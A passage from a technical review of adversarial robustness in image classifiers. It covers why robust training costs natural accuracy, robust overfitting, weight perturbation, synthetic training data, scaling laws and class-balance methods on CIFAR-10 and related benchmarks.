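An attacker with radius ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise in the weights doesn't cancel in that sum. At ε = 0.25 the shift is about 10,200, enough to fool the classifier on just over half of new inputs. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The attacker can then shift the score by only about 2,900, and the classifier is almost always right.

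This explains why robust accuracy can be low, but not why natural accuracy falls. In this model, θ gives the best weights with or without an attacker, so a better estimate of θ improves both accuracies.

Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs, which are not Gaussian. On SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, natural accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network could fit the whole training set under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%.

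They also showed why MNIST is different. If every feature is +1 or −1, as MNIST's nearly black and white pixels almost are, rounding each value removes any change smaller than 1. One training example can then be enough for robust accuracy too. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This probably also helps explain why increasing β reduces clean accuracy so little on MNIST.

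Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which a shortage of data can hurt natural accuracy as well. Each input has many random features of +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule turns them into a label. One more feature equals the label times a tiny number. An ordinary learner can read the label off this extra feature and always be right. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the rule instead.

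With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest a learner can do no better than guessing. No learning method can average more than about 50.6% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. A learner that ignores the tiny feature also has only about 50.6% natural accuracy. Photographs must be much easier, because similar photographs usually have the same label, while the labels in this construction follow an arbitrary rule.

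### Correct extra data can still mislead

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that, in linear regression without noise, adding correctly labelled perturbations to the training data can make the learned predictor worse on natural inputs. This can happen even though the true predictor is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

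In their three-dimensional example, the only training point is (0, 0, 1). Many predictors fit it, and training picks the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length. If the true weights are (1, 0, 1), training on this point gives (0, 0, 1), where only the first weight is wrong. Adding the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the shortest solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second weight, which was correct, wrong.

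Whether this hurts depends on how much each feature varies in the data. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from

$$1\times1^2 = 1 \quad\text{to}\quad 1\times0.5^2+10\times0.5^2 = 2.75$$

In this example, extra data raise the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data can't raise the error if all directions have equal variance or if the training points span the whole space.

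A second example shows how this could happen with perturbed images. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie along it. A smooth curve through those points is nearly straight and follows the overall trend well. Robust training also requires the curve to be flat around each point, so the curve has to bend sharply between steps and can end up far from the true function where data are sparse.

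This explanation requires three conditions. The label must stay constant within the perturbation ball, there must be too little data to determine the predictor, and the training method must be biased towards the wrong kind of simple function. Photographs perturbed by at most 8/255 very likely meet the first condition. CIFAR-10 networks fit their training images almost perfectly but can still misclassify other images, which suggests that the second is met too. The third is harder to check because nobody knows exactly which functions deep networks are biased towards. The proof covers only linear regression.

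If lack of data is the cause, the loss of natural accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues had reported that, with ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial training helped natural accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when there were many.

Both results may be right. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that with a weak attacker, the gap in natural accuracy can grow and then disappear as data are added. With an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the gap persists even with infinite data. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap. A curve that stops at 50,000 images can't show what happens as the amount of data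 grows without limit.

The top-ranked RobustBench network, which trained on extra synthetic images, is better evidence that the accuracy loss in the β table is not fixed. It has higher natural accuracy and higher AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 than any CIFAR-10 result in the table, although the networks differ in more than their training data.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. This result may seem to contradict the idea that robustness needs more data.

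But the hardest distributions already need many examples for ordinary learning. The Gaussian problem is unusually easy without an attacker, since one example is enough for natural accuracy. The general guarantee still requires thousands, because linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000. Robust learning could therefore need many more examples than ordinary learning on particular distributions, possibly including photographs.

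### How far apart are real classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four data sets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Closest pair, test and training image | Closest pair, both training images | Twice the attack radius |
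|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, these figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the radius, so no two of these images with different labels have overlapping balls. The MNIST row uses a radius of 0.1, but its distances also exceed twice the more usual 0.3.

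Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Suppose all possible images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker changes an image of a ship by 0.031, the result is within 0.031 of the ship class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a ship. The score for each class also changes gradually as the image changes, so a neural network should be able to approximate this classifier.

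The theorem covers every image that could occur, but the measurements were made only on the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect close pairs to be too rare to matter much. But in high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the classes overlap completely.

If we drew 50,000 inputs from the Tsipras model, with 10,000 weak features each, every pair would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while twice the attack radius is only 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that distribution. The measurements therefore rule out a conflict between the images we have, but not in the distribution they came from.

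*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates that the classes in CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST overlap, with a lowest possible natural error of 3.1% to 5.2% and a lowest possible robust error of 25.0% to 32.7%. By this estimate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be at most 75% at a radius of only 2/255. That is hard to believe when the top RobustBench network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at four times that radius. Unless AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples, the estimate is probably too pessimistic.

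If the classes overlap only slightly, the unavoidable loss of accuracy may be small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the best robust decision boundary with the best ordinary one when any classifier is allowed. For two classes whose densities cross cleanly at the boundary, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth enough. The alternating intervals don't contradict this, because their distribution changes with ε.

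The constant depends on the data, so the result doesn't give the size of the accuracy loss at 8/255. Its version for finite samples also needs more than ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values per image and a radius of 0.031, that is a number with almost 7,000 digits.

### Is the training method to blame?

Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network of practical size may not be able to represent it. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) respond to Yang and colleagues, arguing that separation between classes is not enough. A network can robustly classify N separated training images of dimension d with about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, N·d is about 154 million. But low robust error on new images can require exponentially many parameters in d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

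This is a worst-case result, and photographs may be far from the worst case. If images vary in only k independent ways, the growth is exponential in k instead of d, but nobody knows k precisely for photographs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a related result, that classifiers need on the order of N·d parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions.

Yang and colleagues also compared accuracy on training and test images. These are their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at radius 0.031:

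| Training | Natural, training images | Natural, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD-AT | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The robust networks were both accurate and robust on their training images, and almost all of their loss of natural accuracy appears on new images. This is strong evidence that the networks were large enough to fit the training set, and that the immediate problem is generalisation. It doesn't show whether the method or the amount of data is at fault, since a better method might generalise from the same images. It also doesn't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution itself, because a large network could also memorise a sample from the Tsipras model, which has such a conflict.

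Some theoretical work supports blaming the method. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro about an idealised form of adversarial training, which picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. The result shows that this procedure can fail on new data even when the family it chooses from contains a perfectly robust classifier. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this failure by running the procedure on many random subsets, each with about half of the examples, and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. They leave a practical version for training networks to future work.

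## How far can the accuracy cost be reduced?

On CIFAR-10, the loss of natural accuracy has fallen from about ten points for the original TRADES network to about two for the best networks, whose robust accuracy is also 20 points higher. Most of the improvement came from training on extra images, which have recently been synthetic. Stopping training early and perturbing the network's weights also help, mainly by raising robust accuracy. Methods that vary the attack or the weight given to each image have mostly either improved results little or raised one kind of accuracy while lowering the other.

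### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images when they train for longer, which ordinary classifiers rarely do. They ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD at radius 8/255 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

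Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It is a slower decline than the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training. It appeared on every data set they tried:

| Data set and radius | Best accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
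| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved after the training pass with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that pass on the test images would bias the result, but choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images works almost as well. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best pass on the test images.

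Early stopping also affects how PGD-AT compares with later methods. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, so its published result depended on stopping early. Their early-stopped PGD-AT network had 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES under the same attack. TRADES usually keeps a small lead on CIFAR-10 under equal settings, though, so Rice and colleagues were slightly too strong in concluding that early stopping could match almost all the improvements since PGD-AT.

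The gain is in robust accuracy only. On RobustBench, the early-stopped network is 9.4 points ahead of the 2017 PGD-AT network under AutoAttack but 1.8 points behind it in natural accuracy. (The early-stopped network is also twice as wide.)

None of the usual remedies for overfitting beat early stopping when used alone. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 had 51.2% robust accuracy with cutout (which masks part of each image), 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images), and 44.8% with stronger weight decay. Using a smaller network does not help either, because wider networks reached higher robust accuracy even though they also overfitted. Extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

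### Perturbing the weights

Early stopping avoids the decline by skipping the rest of training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduces AWP, a method intended to make the rest of training useful. It is based on the observation that small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss on adversarial examples early in training, but raise it sharply when robust overfitting occurs. A network in such a sharp minimum fits its training images well, but can have a much higher loss on a slightly different set of images.

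AWP therefore trains the network to withstand changes to its weights as well as to its images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here v is the change to the weights and l indexes the network's layers. The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because a ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's are divided by 10. Each training step works as follows.

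1. Run PGD on the images in the batch.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights to raise the average loss on those adversarial images. Limit the change in each layer to a fraction γ of its size, 0.5% in the main experiments.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights. Then undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

Each image is still perturbed separately, but all the images share one change to the weights, v, so the search for v can't be split into a separate problem for each image. If a change to the weights raises one image's loss by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.4, the total loss rises by only 0.1. Searching for v adds about 8% to the training time.

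AWP almost stopped the decline. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 52.79% at its best to 44.44% at the end of PGD-AT, but only from 55.39% to 54.73% with AWP. These are the results for wide residual networks at radius 8/255. The last two methods use extra data, and robust self-training is TRADES with unlabelled images:

| Method | Natural, without → with AWP | AutoAttack, without → with AWP |
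|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07% → 85.57% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 51.10% → 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89% → 88.33% | 54.92% → 57.39% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% → 88.25% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

AWP raised both natural and robust accuracy in three of the five comparisons. With robust self-training, it lowered natural accuracy by 1.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points. The TRADES baseline could have been stronger, but AWP is still 2.4 points more robust than the better-tuned version by Pang and colleagues, at almost the same natural accuracy.

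Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) also support the link with flatness in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. Using a measure of flatness that is unaffected by rescaling the layers, they found that early stopping picks flatter minima and that more robust variants of adversarial training also tend to have flatter minima. But flatness alone does not ensure high robust accuracy. In the AWP experiments, early stopping gave the flattest minimum of the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had reached only 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Raising γ to 2% made the minimum even flatter but lowered robust accuracy.

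### Extra images

If robust training needs more images than ordinary training, unlabelled images should help, because an ordinary classifier is accurate enough to label them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) for the two Gaussian classes that Schmidt and colleagues had studied. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest, and averaging these newly labelled examples gives a robust classifier. This takes only a constant factor more examples than if all of them came with labels.

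For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 images from a large web collection, labelled them with an ordinary network and trained with the TRADES loss. The resulting network had 89.69% natural accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.8 and 6.5 points above the original TRADES network. On SVHN, they hid the true labels of 531,000 images to measure how much the guessed labels reduced accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one point of robust accuracy, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

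The extra images have to resemble the original ones. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.83 points of robust accuracy by increasing the number of web images from 200,000 to 500,000, but using a million gave no further gain. Their explanation is that as more images are extracted, a smaller share belongs to the ten classes.

Synthetic images avoid that limit. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model trains only on CIFAR-10 and makes images of a requested class, so they come with labels. When there are more than a million of them, 20% of each training batch still consists of original images. The networks below all have the same architecture, a 28-layer residual network of width 10. The first row is the TRADES result of Gowal and colleagues, and the others are RobustBench entries at radius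 8/255:

| Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| 500,000 from the web (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million synthetic (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Training on generated images raises both clean and robust accuracy substantially without a larger network. The quality of the images matters as well as the quantity, since 20 million from the 2023 generator helped more than 100 million from 2021, although the training recipes also differed. A generator trained on the same 50,000 images as the network can still help, probably because robust networks memorise their training set, and a constant supply of new, plausible images makes that harder.

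*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier with TRADES on the synthetic images and adds an objective that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of the frozen diffusion model. The paper reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Progress has been slower without extra images. The best such entry on RobustBench has 86.10% natural accuracy and 58.09% robust accuracy, the latter five points higher than TRADES. A 2022 entry uses the same architecture as the original TRADES network but relies on better data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). It has 88.71% natural accuracy and 57.81% robust accuracy, which are 3.8 and 4.7 points higher than TRADES.

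### How far does scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the gains depend on scale. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

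where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are positive constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Worse images raise both B and E.

With good synthetic images, the network and the data set should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous best network was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy against the larger network's 70.69%, with nearly equal natural accuracy. A larger training run produced the network that ranks first on RobustBench, with 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 8.8 and 20.6 points above the original TRADES network. Part of this kind of lead remains when attackers have a budget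 shared across samples.

Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the top network after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under gradient attacks that approximate the added operation, which is below the original network's score. Its apparent gain therefore came from weaker attacks, and its natural accuracy is slightly lower too.

The formula predicts that even with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the computation used for the top network. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong, but returns already diminish within the measured range.

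*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average success rate of its attacks by about 13 points. Those attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst case.

### How well do people do?

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether anyone could reach 100% accuracy on attacked images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 AutoAttack images that their best network got wrong, and then the unaltered versions. On average, they were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images. If people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

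This is close to the predicted plateau, but the two numbers measure different things. The attack targeted the network, not people, so images designed to fool people could lower the human figure. The study also had only three participants. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions works out at about 89%, so roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error would have occurred without any attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. So a change of 8/255 can alter what a small photograph shows, which weakens the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. An attack on a robust network seems more likely to do this, because it has to change features that people also use.

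Leaving out the invalid images raises the top network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. That makes the test fairer, but it changes the task, and the network hasn't become any more robust.

### The cost that remains

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the natural accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks with that of ordinary ones. Among networks whose exact architecture had a published ordinary result, the average gap on CIFAR-10 was 7.9 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 4.0 points at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the radius is 4/255. As of July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench was from 2024.

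These averages include many old networks. The original TRADES network is about 10 points less accurate than an ordinary wide residual network (95.2%). The top entry, at 93.68%, is only about two points less accurate than comparable ordinary networks, which have 95.3% to 96.0% accuracy.

The two-point cost may still be an underestimate, because the ordinary networks were trained without extra images. When Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their 500,000 web images, it reached 96.4% natural accuracy, 6.7 points above the robust network trained on the same data. A fair baseline for the top entry would be an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same synthetic images.

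On CIFAR-100, the top network in Bunzel's comparison has 75.13% natural accuracy and 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison puts its natural accuracy 20.2 points below an ordinary network's, but this must be a mistake, because it implies that the ordinary network has 95.34% accuracy, the figure listed for CIFAR-10. An ordinary 28-layer network of width 10 has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 5.6 points. Even with this smaller gap, the top network still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack.

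### Treating images differently

PGD-AT and TRADES treat every image alike, including images that the network already gets wrong. MART gives those more weight. If p(x) is the network's prediction for the unaltered image and p(x′) its prediction for the adversarial one, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\big)+w\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

with a fixed weight w. The first two terms train on the adversarial image with its true label, raising the probability of the correct class and lowering that of the strongest wrong one. The last term is the TRADES penalty, scaled by how little probability the correct class has on the unaltered image. A correct-class probability of 0.3 gives a factor of 0.7, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05.

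Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after it finds an image that fools the network, so the network trains on weaker examples. Geometry-aware training puts more weight on images that are easy to push across the decision boundary. The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of about 8/255. The networks trained without extra images have 34 layers and the others have 28. All have width 10.

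| Method | Extra images | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | No | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Friendly adversarial training | No | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| MART | No | 84.17% | 51.10% |
| TRADES with self-training | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Geometry-aware training | Yes | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| MART | Yes | 87.50% | 56.29% |

Friendly and geometry-aware training score almost the same as TRADES. MART is worse on both measures. It had beaten TRADES against 20-step PGD, by 58.56% to 56.33%, but that advantage disappeared under a stronger test.

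Margin maximisation gives each image its own radius, based on its current distance from the decision boundary. Its RobustBench entry has 84.36% natural accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy. Both are lower than the 2017 PGD-AT network's, but the margin-maximisation network is much narrower. Testing at one fixed radius may also understate the method's robustness, since it is designed to push the boundary as far from each image as possible.

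A method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli raises both natural and robust accuracy. It tries to keep training from pushing the decision boundary further from an image than robustness requires. RobustBench has fairly close comparisons for it, since other entries use the same architectures and also train on a million synthetic images. With a ResNet-18, natural accuracy is 3.3 points higher (86.86% against 83.53%) and robust accuracy is 0.4 points higher. With the larger 28-layer network, the gains are only 0.8 and 0.2 points.

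### Uneven robustness between classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Some classes are harder to defend even when all classes have the same number of training images. The problem is worse on long-tailed data, where a few classes supply most of the images and an attacker can choose to target the rare classes.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting this by attacking rare classes with a larger radius and common classes with a smaller one. To see the problem with a single feature, suppose its mean is +1 for a common class and −1 for a rare one, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the common class is three times as frequent. The best boundary for a radius of 0.3 is then at about −0.2, closer to the rare class. Under attack at that radius, the classifier gets 96% of the common class right but only 84% of the rare one.

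If training uses a radius of 0.1 for the common class and 0.5 for the rare one, the best boundary moves to about zero. Both classes then have 92% accuracy under the original attack, but on a test set with the same imbalance, overall robust accuracy falls from 93.3% to 91.9%. In this example, the method moves robustness from the common class to the rare one, which may be what the user wants, but doesn't increase the total.

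The full method, RobustLT, also adjusts the strength of the attack between training steps. This is meant to avoid abrupt changes in the attack, which could do harm because a bound on the final robust loss grows with the Wasserstein distance between successive sets of adversarial examples. Earlier methods mostly corrected the class scores for how common each class is. RobustLT can be added to such methods, and the paper reports better robustness and balance between classes on long-tailed data sets.

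### Changing the objective

Another approach is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. The best-known entry of this kind on RobustBench, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% natural accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single robust network of the same type as its robust half, trained on as many synthetic images, has 93.25% and 70.69%. Mixing therefore adds about two points of natural accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. This is a better trade-off than lowering β from 5 to 1 in TRADES, which added 5.3 points of natural accuracy and lost 6.0 points of robust accuracy.

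Pang, Lin and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness could be reconciled by defining robustness differently. Their training method also gives a small gain under the old definition. The 28-layer network they trained on a million synthetic images scores 88.61% for accuracy and 61.04% for robustness on the usual tests, which is 1.3 and 0.3 points above the comparable entry in the table of extra images.

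Wang and colleagues, who proposed the dummy-class method, question whether an image and its adversarial version should have the same training label. The adversarial versions of up to 40% of CIFAR-10 test images fooled all four of their robust networks, which they take as a sign that the usual objective is too strict. But the top RobustBench network, trained with the ordinary TRADES loss, fails on only 26% of the test images under a stronger attack. Many of the images that fooled all four networks must therefore be learnable with more data and a larger network.

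Wang and colleagues give each class a twin during training, so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes. The label for an unaltered image of a ship might put 0.8 on "ship" and 0.2 on its twin, with those weights reversed for an attacked image. They split the weight because putting all of it on one class makes the network overfit to the attack used in training. At test time, either answer counts as "ship". They report that adding the twin classes to four standard methods, including PGD-AT and TRADES, raises both natural and robust accuracy.

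The classifier must still choose among ten classes, so the method does not make the test easier by definition. It also cannot remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that comes from the data, because limits like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved apply to any classifier, including one that merges 20 classes into ten. It could only remove a loss of accuracy that comes from the way networks are trained.

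The robust accuracy depends on what the attacker knows. An attack on the 20 raw scores can raise the loss by moving a ship into its twin class, which causes no error once the two classes are merged. Wang and colleagues keep the merging step outside the network's gradient computation and present this as another obstacle for attackers. But a white-box attacker would know about the step and could directly target the 18 classes that count as errors. The claim to have improved both accuracies needs to hold under that attack.
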